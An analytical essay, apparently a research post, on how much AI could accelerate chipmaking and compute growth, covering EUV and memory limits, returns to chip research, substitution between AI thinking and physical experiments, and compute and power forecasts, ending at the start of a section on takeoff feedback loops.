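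The baseline is harder to defend. If there were 250–300 EUV machines at the start of 2026, ASML's plans would increase that number by 22–28% a year through 2028. Leading-edge wafer output will grow more slowly, because many machines will go to memory makers and newer processes need more EUV exposures per wafer. But high demand alone may push its growth past 14%, and perhaps past the engineer's range, before AI does all the office work. So growth above 18.2% would not by itself show that the engineer was wrong about AI.

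### What could raise the ceiling

#### Wafers from phones and PCs

The engineer's estimate covers all leading-edge chips, and AI chips can grow much faster than the total. If AI chips went from 12% to 50% of leading-edge wafers over five years while capacity grew 14% a year, they would use eight times as many wafers. This would require AI chip buyers to outbid other customers, but no new technology. The gain from a rising share is temporary, because the share cannot pass 100%.

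Patel argues that little capacity is left to shift away from phones and PCs, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. That seems too strong, because a company can be the largest customer while buying well under half of the output, and Epoch AI's 12% figure covered chips that shipped as recently as 2025. Patel also expects higher memory prices to cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, which would free both memory and logic wafers. The capacity freed will be proportionally smaller than the drop in sales, because most of the lost sales will be cheap phones with little memory.

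For memory, the exchange rate is poor. A wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM costs phones and PCs three or four gigabytes. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead. The difficulty is the speed of the connection:

**bandwidth = connections × transfers per second / 8**

An HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 mm of the processor's edge and has 2,048 connections, each making 10 billion transfers a second, which gives about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM on the same stretch of edge would have 64 to 128 connections, each making up to 8 billion transfers a second, or 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in total. The processor would get 20 to 40 times less data and spend most of its time waiting. Slower AI services could tolerate some of this delay, but Patel doubts that many customers want them.

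#### Older fabs

Fabs can make 7 nm chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times on older lithography machines. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the B100, two generations later, only about three times as many. Older fabs might therefore add tens of gigawatts of compute a year.

Dylan Patel replied that comparing operations per second understates the gap, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between nearby chips, and about 0.1 between racks. When less computing fits on one chip, more data has to travel over the slower links. Patel said Blackwell runs certain large models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the previous generation, though it does only two or three times as many operations per second.

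But Hopper and Blackwell use essentially the same process node, as Patel acknowledges. Most of that 20-fold gain must therefore have come from packaging, memory and networking, and some of it could carry over to new 7 nm designs. Patel agrees that 7 nm chips could combine more dies in a package, and that the industry might use older fabs if demand became extreme enough. AI tools could make that cheaper by speeding up chip design for old processes. Such chips would still use more electricity and need HBM, which makers increasingly produce with EUV.

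#### More from each machine

EUV machines run well below their rated speed. Raising the average from 75 to 90 wafers an hour would increase output by 20% with no new EUV machines. That equals the upper end of what the engineer's growth rates imply after five years. Evertiq reports that strong demand for productivity upgrades raised ASML's service and upgrade revenue to €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than ASML had forecast. The planned 1,000-watt light source would increase output further.

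A change in memory design could have a similar effect. Memory makers hope to stack DRAM cells vertically, as they already do in flash storage, so that each EUV exposure produces many more bits. Patel expects this 3D DRAM around the end of the decade or early in the next, after a major refitting of the fabs. This is one of the few places where AI could directly raise the limit set by EUV machines, by shortening the development of the new process.

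#### Faster construction and robots

The engineer's range of 18 to 38 months for building a fab is evidence that construction can go faster. Slow countries could save up to 20 months by matching fast ones, several times the saving the engineer expects from AI scheduling. Concrete takes a month to harden in every country, so most of the difference must come from other causes, such as permits, labour and experience.

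Elon Musk has proposed a fab that would process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Patel thinks Musk could probably build the clean room in a year or two but would struggle to develop a working process, which depends on knowledge that TSMC has built up over decades. AI might help with both, but neither Musk's plan nor Patel's answer relies on it.

Robots could matter more outside the fab than inside it. The engineer's argument is strong for wafer production, which involves little manual work, but building fabs and making parts for EUV machines involve much more. Robots that did this work reliably would ease the shortage of specialised workers that Patel describes at ASML's suppliers. Those suppliers have no such robots in use, and even with them they would need time to make more of their own precision equipment.

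### What would refute the engineer's estimate

The engineer named several developments that would change the conclusion, including simulations that predict yield without wafer runs, a way to harden concrete in hours, and a new lithography method that replaces EUV and is easy to produce in volume. Another is ASML increasing its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would take growth of about 75% a year, while ASML's July plan would reach about 110 machines in that time.

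Delivery times would distinguish the effect of AI from the effect of more spending better than production totals would. More spending produces more fabs and machines, but each one takes about as long to build as before. If AI were speeding up the physical work, fabs would go from groundbreaking to first wafers in well under 18 months, EUV machines would arrive much less than 12 months after being ordered, and new processes would reach good yields after fewer wafer runs. An EUV order can wait longer for a production slot than ASML takes to build the machine, which could hide some of the speedup. The time taken for assembly and installation, seven to nine months, is a better measure than the time from order to delivery.

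## How much chip progress more research buys

The number of wafers depends on fabs and machines, which AI can't multiply quickly. The computing power per wafer depends much more on research, and AI could multiply at least the thinking part of research much sooner. How much that would speed up chip progress depends on how much chips have improved with each past increase in research, and on how well extra thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments.

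### Adding research to Wright's law

The two-factor learning curve extends Wright's law with a term for research:

**C = C₀ · Q^(−b) · R^(−a)**

C is unit cost and Q is cumulative production, as before. R is cumulative research, meaning all the research effort that has gone into the technology so far. The exponents b and a measure how strongly cost responds to production and to research. When both grow at steady rates, the formula turns into a sum:

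**yearly fall in cost = b · growth of Q + a · growth of R**

Rates are continuously compounded, so growth of 28% a year means multiplying by 1.32 each year. Suppose cumulative production grows 30% a year and cumulative research 5%, with exponents of b = 0.3 on production and a = 3 on research. Cost then falls 9% + 15% = 24% a year. An analyst who fitted Wright's law without the research term would find a learning rate of 43%, close to the long-run figure for transistors. If AI doubled the growth of cumulative research to 10%, cost would fall 39% a year and the fitted learning rate would rise to 59%, even though neither exponent had changed.

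Past data can't easily separate the effect of research (a) from that of production (b), since the two rose together. Most estimates of the returns to research avoid the problem by setting b to zero, which credits all progress to research. The exponent a then equals the returns to research, which is the number of times price-performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

### Eighteen times the researchers

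In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the salary of a high-skilled worker. Chip density had doubled at a fairly steady pace since the early 1970s, but the number of researchers needed for a doubling had grown more than 18-fold, so research productivity had fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues also found falling productivity in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

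Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how fast AI might advance, uses the same spending data and finds that price-performance doubles about five times for each doubling of cumulative research, so the returns are better than they first appear. The research organisation Forethought has since based its own estimates on this figure.

Davidson took research spending by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, extended it past 2015, adjusted it for inflation and added it up over the years. The returns are the growth rate of computing per dollar divided by the growth rate of this total:

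| Period | Returns to research | Growth of computing per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% a year | 7.9% a year |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Both findings follow from the same model, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out:

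**growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ**

A is the efficiency of the technology, E is the research effort in a given year, and θ is a constant. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. For the growth rate to stay constant while A rises, E^λ has to rise at the same rate as A^β. A then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E, and this ratio is the returns to research.

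An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. If chip density doubled every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, it doubled about 21 times, which gives returns of 5. Each doubling of density then took about 15% more research than the one before, which compounds over 21 doublings to a factor of about 18. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, gives 25 doublings, which implies returns of 6. Ideas did get harder to find, but the returns were still very high. Davidson notes that Bloom and colleagues estimate returns of only about one-third for the economy as a whole, so doubling productivity takes eight times as much research.

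Equitable Growth also objects to the word "harder". Chips were already some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones together and, unsurprisingly, took many more people. The objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't affect forecasts, which depend on how much research the next doubling will take.

### Reasons to expect less than five

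By Davidson's estimates, returns fell from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the decade after. The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find at a steady rate, so falling returns mean that the difficulty is growing at an increasing rate. The size of the fall is uncertain, because these estimates use prices from only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018), and one unusual price would change the result a lot. Davidson's best estimate of current returns is 5.2, the figure for graphics processors. This avoids the strongest decades, but returns could still fall further. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, lowered their estimate because the easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI does the research.

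#### Whose research counts

The estimate of 5.2 divides growth in the price-performance of graphics processors by growth in research spending across the whole chip industry. Nvidia's own research spending grew much faster, at about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28% growth in price-performance by that 14% gives returns of 2. This is probably too low, because Nvidia's chips also improved thanks to research at TSMC and ASML, and TSMC's research budget grew only 4–5% a year. Davidson suggests using narrow measures for short periods, when companies adapt existing process nodes to AI, and broad ones for long periods, when the industry has to invent new kinds of hardware. On that view, an AI system that sped up only chip design would face returns nearer 2 than 5.

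#### Learning by doing

Setting b to zero attributes to research whatever chipmakers learned from production. The best evidence on how to divide progress between the two comes from another industry. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of American military products in the Second World War, in which accumulated production and a separate time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. The war set production targets, so lower costs are less likely to have caused higher output than they are with chips. If production also accounted for half of the progress in graphics processors, the returns to research would be 2.6.

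Funk and Magee's 13 technologies improved without any production to learn from. This suggests that research may deserve more than half the credit for chip progress, but it doesn't settle how to divide that credit between research and production.

Singh and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that long-run progress does not depend on research effort, in which case more research would not speed it up. They take as a sign of this Magee and co-authors' finding that Moore's law held even when the number of patents did not grow exponentially. But patents are a rough measure of effort, and Bloom and colleagues' spending data show that effort in chips rose enormously. Nobody knows whether Moore's law would have continued without that increase, so the possibility can't be ruled out, though it would be strange if 18 times as many researchers had contributed nothing.

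#### Nearer physical limits

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips can improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm and about a million-fold before reaching physical limits. Returns to research must fall to zero at those limits. Davidson's earlier model assumes that returns fall by an equal amount with each tenfold improvement until then.

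The assumption of constant returns matters even for the next doubling of cumulative research, which would take about 13 years at the old growth rate of 5.4%. With constant returns of 5.2, that doubling would improve price-performance 37-fold. If a million-fold improvement is still available, the gain would be 24-fold, and if only a 100-fold improvement is, it would be 12-fold. In response to concerns about limits, Davidson argues that a new paradigm might also bring faster progress than the current one. It might, but it would have to be ready for mass production in time, and the slow arrival of EUV is not encouraging.

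### What research consists of

These figures describe increases in every research input at once, including researchers, test wafers, machines and laboratories. AI mainly adds thinking. Davidson and colleagues assume that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, so they multiply the 5 doublings of price-performance from doubling every input by 0.6 and get 3 from doubling the thinking alone. They don't give a source for the 60%, and the true share surely varies across the industry. Chip designers run most of their experiments on computers, and more computers let them run more at once. But process engineers need wafers that spend months in a fab, and toolmakers need working prototypes.

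Even the thinking involved in chip research may not be easy to automate. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over chip research later than software research because much of the knowledge passes from senior specialists to junior ones and never reaches the AI companies, the tasks are more varied, and AI can't check its answers without physical experiments.

Multiplying by 0.6 is also a good approximation only for small changes, because a large increase in thinking would soon exhaust what can be learned from a fixed number of test wafers.

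#### How well thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. The usual formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies to AI research, looks like this for chips:

**effective research = [w · T^ρ + (1 − w) · X^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

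T is the amount of thinking, X is the amount of experimentation, and w is the weight on thinking. Both inputs start at 1. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes T^w · X^(1−w), and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. At an elasticity below 1, the inputs are complements, and progress has an upper limit if one stays fixed.

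Suppose thinking increases tenfold, experiments stay the same, and the two have equal weights. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, effective research rises 3.2-fold, the square root of 10. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and effective research rises to 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8 times its old level. At that elasticity, even unlimited thinking would only double effective research, since 1/0.5 = 2.

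The closest estimate of the real elasticity covers research in the whole US economy. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) measured the stock of research equipment and buildings from 1968 to 2019, used patent applications as the measure of output, and found an elasticity of 0.7–0.8. Patent applications are a crude measure of ideas. There seems to be no comparable estimate for chips. Chip research relies on expensive equipment more than most research does, so its elasticity could be lower.

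Growiec and colleagues also argue that research productivity has fallen because researchers have too little equipment, and not, as Bloom and colleagues argue, because ideas are getting harder to find. If so, adding AI researchers without adding equipment would make the shortage worse.

Davidson is much more optimistic. In a summary published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. If labour and equipment have equal weights, that ceiling corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87.

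| Elasticity | Effective research with 10 times more thinking | With 1,000 times more thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.87 (Davidson's guess) | 2.9 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ten times more thinking gives a gain of 2.4 to 3.2 for any elasticity from 0.7 to 1, so a sizable error in the elasticity causes only a modest error in the gain. At 1,000 times more thinking, the same range gives gains from 4.5 to 32. The larger multiple is worth considering because companies can copy AI systems far more easily than they can train engineers.

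The weights matter less than the elasticity. With Davidson and colleagues' 60% weight on thinking, a tenfold increase in thinking gives a 4.0-fold gain at an elasticity of 1 and a 2.2-fold gain at 0.5.

#### What the recipe contest suggests

If the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are equal, unlimited thinking can at most double effective research, so it can at most halve the number of experiments needed for the same result. In the Lam Research contest, adding an algorithm to the best engineer's work halved the cost of finding an etching recipe, which is about as much as unlimited thinking could do under those assumptions. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore looks too pessimistic for tuning a single step.

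But the contest ran on a simulator, and the number of rounds fell by only about 14%. For a fab that has to wait months for each full run, the number of rounds matters more than the cost of each recipe. When engineers join hundreds of steps into a working process, the elasticity may well be 0.5 or lower. AI could help by choosing more informative experiments, as the algorithm did. Forethought argues similarly that in software research, better-chosen experiments speed up progress until researchers have fully optimised them, after which progress slows if computing power stays fixed.

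### Ten times more thinking for five years

Suppose AI multiplied the thinking in chip research by ten overnight, and thinking and experiments both kept growing 5.4% a year. A year of research, which normally adds about 5.4% to the cumulative total, would then add about 17% at an elasticity of 1. After five years, cumulative research would be 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, or 1.2 times at an elasticity of 0.5.

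Without AI, price-performance growing at 28% a year would improve about fourfold over the five years. The extra gain from AI depends on the elasticity and on which of the doubts about the returns are justified:

| Returns to research | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 throughout | 8.6 times | 4.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2.6, because production caused half of past progress | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
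| 5.2 now, falling to zero after 100-fold improvement | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The smallest gain equals about a year and a half of ordinary progress, and the largest nearly eight years. In the middle column, at the lower end of Growiec and colleagues' range, chips are about three to five years ahead of schedule. Even the gains in the cautious cases are large compared with AI's visible contribution to chipmaking so far.

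All nine figures are probably too high for chips that buyers could install after five years. Research results take time to reach production, and a process improvement found in the fourth year would not be in chips sold in the fifth. Duplicated work would slow progress further. If λ were 0.5, a 3.2-fold increase in effective research would at first make progress only 1.8 times as fast. Davidson shows that λ can't be estimated from past data, because steady growth gives the same forecast for any value. The value of λ changes the forecast only when research suddenly speeds up, as it would here, and a lower λ then delays the gain without reducing its eventual size.

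### When the slope would change

A single tenfold increase in thinking would produce a level shift, though the full effect would take decades to arrive. Whether continued growth in thinking would keep the slope steeper depends on the elasticity. After the first tenfold increase, another doubling of thinking adds 41% to effective research at an elasticity of 1, 18% at 0.7 and 5% at 0.5. At an elasticity of exactly 1, effective research grows at the average of the two inputs' growth rates. If thinking grew 50% a year and experiments 5.4%, effective research would grow about 28% a year, five times as fast as before, for as long as AI kept expanding the thinking. At any lower elasticity, each doubling adds less than the last, and effective research eventually grows only as fast as experiments do. Thinking alone can therefore produce a lasting slope change only if the elasticity is at least 1,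 which is above both Growiec and colleagues' estimate and Davidson's guess.

Chipmakers could also run more experiments by setting aside more wafers for research, building development fabs and ordering more test equipment. Abundant AI thinking would make each of these more valuable, because AI would always be available to use the results. Davidson guesses that research spending could grow about 17% a year once companies and governments recognised what advanced AI was worth, similar to growth at ASML (17% a year) and Nvidia (19%) between 2016 and 2021. If cumulative research of all kinds grew that fast, returns of 5.2 would make price-performance double about every nine months.

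If annual research spending switched from 5% growth to 17% overnight, cumulative spending would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year, because decades of earlier research make up most of the total. A sudden jump in spending would shorten the delay, but Davidson doubts that the research sector could use so much money well at once. AI could help the sector absorb the money by doing the work of researchers, but the wafers and machines would still have to come from the same fabs and toolmakers that are trying to meet demand for AI chips.

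## What faster chip progress would do to compute forecasts

Forecasts of computing power usually start from the chips already sold. Epoch AI estimates that these chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier.

The growth rate depends on the starting year. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Josh You in October 2026, puts growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. The lower figure is the better starting point for a forecast because it leaves out 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100. That growth looks like a one-time surge from a small base.

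Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July.

Compute forecasts depend heavily on which growth trend they assume. After five years, growth of 3.3-fold a year gives four times as much computing power as growth of 2.5-fold a year. The two ends of the 90% range around the 3.3 figure differ eightfold over the same period. Any effect of AI on chip progress would have to be large to stand out against this uncertainty.

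### Computing power and gigawatts

Power capacity grows more slowly than computing power, because leading chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that their computing power rose from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the same year, a factor of 4.5.

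Global computing power tripled in 2025, which implies that gigawatts roughly doubled. In the most recent year measured in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, computing power grew 2.6-fold, which implies that gigawatts grew about 1.9-fold.

AI chips have improved in computing per watt and per dollar at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on them buys roughly as many watts as it did years ago. Growth in gigawatts therefore roughly tracks growth in spending. For a given budget, better chips raise the number of H100-equivalents but hardly change the number of gigawatts.

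### The forecasts

Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027's compute forecast in April 2025. It has the world's AI computing power growing 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean split the growth into two factors:

**growth in compute = growth in chip efficiency (1.35) × growth in chip production (1.65)**

Efficiency here means computing power per square millimetre of chip, so it leaves out gains from putting more silicon in each package. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 but to use 2.4 times as much silicon. That would make it 2.5 times as efficient after three years, a gain of about 1.35 times a year, in line with the historical trend.

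Production, measured by total area of AI chips, depended on packaging and memory. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, but divided that twofold growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make. Harder packaging lowers yields, for example, and factories have to refit their lines. Dean also expected wafer supply to become the limit after 2027 and slow production growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

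Dean's forecast has held up well so far, though it has been slightly low. It put the total at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI counted 20 million. It projected 40 million for the end of 2026, but the total will be about 53 million if sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025. The two counts differ somewhat in which chips they include, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of about 13 million. Spending is also ahead of the forecast. Dean expected $600 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027, but by May 2026 Epoch AI expected the annual rate to approach $1 trillion that year.

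Dean included a small contribution from AI to chip design. Automated design raised the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a 9% gain, equal to less than six weeks of growth. Dean expected companies to use their AI researchers mostly on other problems, and further efficiency gains to get harder. This is a striking assumption in a scenario where AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

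The newer forecast, from Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, is that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Yearly growth slows from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. It revises an earlier forecast of 435 gigawatts by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, downward in line with that group's forthcoming work.

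The lower figure looks more plausible. AI 2027 forecast 62 gigawatts for the end of 2027. If the power added each year then grew 25% a year, in step with Dean's slower growth in production, the total would reach only about 220 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Reaching 435 gigawatts would take much faster growth.

A third forecast is lower again. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by all data centres will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple. That tripling is growth of about 1.25-fold a year, a rate Europe 2031 reaches only at the end of its forecast. Europe 2031's path implies about 300 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2030. Running at 60% of capacity, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, far more than the IEA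 expects for all data centres. Current growth supports the higher forecast for the next year or two. After that, the disagreement is mostly about how long spending will keep rising and how quickly the supply chain can respond.

Converting a forecast in gigawatts to computing power also requires an assumption about chip efficiency. On Europe 2031's path, gigawatts grow about 12-fold in six years. Computing power grows about 90-fold if efficiency per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, but only about 37-fold if it improves 1.2-fold a year. AI that sped up chip design could greatly increase that growth without changing the 370 gigawatts.

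### Adding the gains from AI

Dean's split makes it easy to add the effects of AI, because design research mostly changes the first factor and factory research mostly changes the second. The table starts from 2.2-fold annual growth (1.35 × 1.65) and changes one thing at a time for five years.

| What AI changes | Yearly growth in compute sold | Compute sold in year five, relative to no change | Total ever sold by then, relative to no change | Time gained |
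|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2-fold | 1 | 1 | – |
| Efficiency improves at twice the pace | 3.0-fold | 4.5 | 3.7 | 22 months |
| Production growth rises by a quarter | 2.4-fold | 1.6 | 1.5 | 7 months |
| Yield rises once, from 67% to 80% | 2.2-fold after the jump | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 months |

At twice the pace, chips gain two years' worth of efficiency each year, a factor of 1.35² = 1.82. After five years, the extra factor is 1.35⁵, or 4.5. Total compute ever sold rises less because it includes chips sold before the speed-up and in its early years. The last column shows how long the old growth rate would take to produce the same extra compute in year five.

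The efficiency row is the optimistic one. Its 4.5-fold gain in five years assumes a tenfold increase in thinking and, fairly generously, that returns to research stay at 5.2. More cautious assumptions gave about half that gain or less. The row also assumes that better chips arrive from the first year, but a design started today takes about two years to reach data centres. If the faster pace affected only the last three of the five years, the gain would be 2.5-fold.

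In the production row, growth rises by a quarter, from 65% to 81% a year. A quarter is the middle of the fab engineer's 20–30% estimate. Applying it here is generous, because the engineer was describing leading-edge fabs, which grow far more slowly than AI chip output. A second calculation gives almost the same figure. Dean divided the yearly doubling of capacity by 1.2 to account for the growing difficulty of manufacturing. If AI tools removed half of that penalty, production would grow 82% a year. The tools would have to do this with every generation, and EUV machines would still limit total production.

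The yield row describes a one-time increase in compute. Even a rise in yield from 67% to 100% would equal only six months of growth, and it would add nothing while packaging or memory was the tightest constraint.

The gains in the table would matter more if wafer supply became a tighter limit and production slowed as Dean expected. With production growing 1.25-fold a year, total compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year, so the same 4.5-fold efficiency gain would be worth nearly three years of growth instead of two.

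### How much of the total the leading developers use

The companies that train the most capable models do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The share is probably still less than half when xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta are included. The other chips run recommendation systems, smaller models and other workloads.

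These shares are rough. Chips take months to install, so 20 million H100-equivalents sold might mean 16 million in operation with a delay of one quarter, or 12 million with a delay of two. The estimates for each company are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025 based on its electricity use, but only 3.2-fold based on its cloud spending, mostly because the spending method gives a higher figure for the end of 2024. Epoch AI trusts the electricity method more because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity directly.

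A company's computing power grows faster than the world's when its share of the total grows. Dean expected the world's total to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Its share cannot keep growing this fast for long. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

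After that, the leading companies can grow only as fast as the total. The next table shows how this would change a leading company's yearly growth, with and without AI that doubled the pace of efficiency gains.

| Chip production and efficiency | Share growing 1.5-fold a year | Share constant |
|---|---|---|
| Production 1.65-fold, normal efficiency gains | 3.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Production 1.65-fold, efficiency gains twice as fast | 4.5-fold | 3.0-fold |
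| Production 1.25-fold, normal efficiency gains | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Production 1.25-fold, efficiency gains twice as fast | 3.4-fold | 2.3-fold |

Doubling the pace of efficiency gains multiplies a leading company's yearly compute growth by 1.35, but that growth falls by a factor of 1.5 once the company's share of total compute stops rising. Even a very successful chip-research programme would therefore not quite make up for that loss. If production growth also slowed to 1.25-fold a year, the company's compute growth would fall from 3.3-fold a year to 2.3-fold with faster chip progress, or to 1.7-fold without it.

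A constant share is some way off, though perhaps only a few years. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and an internal OpenAI forecast of roughly ten or more in 2027. Both companies mostly rent their compute. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The leading developers' growth therefore depends as much on these companies' willingness to keep building as on the developers' own revenue.

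### Spending

Compute can also be forecast from money:

**growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance**

The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with price-performance improving 49% a year, that gives compute growth of 2.5-fold a year, which matches the measured rate since 2024. With the slower long-run rate of about 30%, it gives 2.2-fold, close to Dean's figure. The two ways of splitting the growth describe the same chips, so they must eventually agree, but a shock can affect them differently. If investors lost confidence and spending stopped rising, the computing power sold would grow only as fast as price-performance, even if fabs could make more.

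Faster chip progress would make spending on compute easier to sustain. Epoch AI considers what happens if the leading developers have no more share to gain and still want their compute to grow fourfold a year. At current rates of price-performance growth, their spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of the world's current output. If price-performance improved twice as fast, spending would have to rise 1.8-fold a year and would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, which is still implausible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

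Money is probably not the tightest limit on compute yet. Campbell Hutcheson (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI warned in May that rapid spending growth after 2026 is not guaranteed. Both can be right, since a company can finance next year's data centres even if the industry cannot sustain that pace of spending growth for five years.

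### Who keeps a cost saving in a shortage

Cutting the cost of chips increases supply only if manufacturers can make more of them. Suppose memory makers can supply enough HBM for one million AI chips a year, and demand is strong enough that all of them sell at $30,000 each. AI tools then cut the cost of making each chip from $7,500 to $6,500. The seller has no reason to lower its price, because it has no extra chips to sell to the customers a lower price would attract. Buyers get the same million chips at the same price, and the saving adds $1 billion a year to profits. Memory makers may take some of that by raising their own prices, and cloud companies that rent out the chips have no reason to charge less either.

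Faster chips would increase the supply of computing power even during a shortage, provided they don't need more of whatever is scarce. If the same million chips each did 10% more useful work, the world would have 10% more computing power, and the seller could charge more for each chip. Better yield would increase the supply only if it applied to the scarce component. In this example, better yield on HBM would increase the number of chips, while better yield on logic dies would reduce the cost of each chip.

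The market in 2026 looks much more like this example than like one with plenty of supply. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year, even though new chips were more efficient than old ones. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the units of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. So for now, most savings in manufacturing cost will probably end up as profit. Some of that profit will pay for new fabs and memory lines, but those take years to start producing.

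A shortage also distorts forecasts that convert spending into computing power. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year. In March, Patel put the cost of renting a gigawatt at roughly $10 billion a year, so Anthropic's spending would pay for about four gigawatts. If rents were 30% higher, it would pay for about three. A forecaster who assumed prices had kept falling on trend would overestimate Anthropic's computing power and might credit better chips for growth that had not occurred.

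## What faster chip progress would do to the speed of AI takeoff

During a takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, AI and chip progress would drive each other. Better AI would design better chips, and those chips would run more and better AI. Compute forecasts usually leave out this feedback because they treat chip progress as an outside influence on AI.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme version of this loop in 1985, which Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over all the research behind it. After the first doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Ord points out that this can't happen, because each doubling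 of chip performance has needed more research than the last, factories take time to produce a new generation, and physics limits how fast chips can get.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

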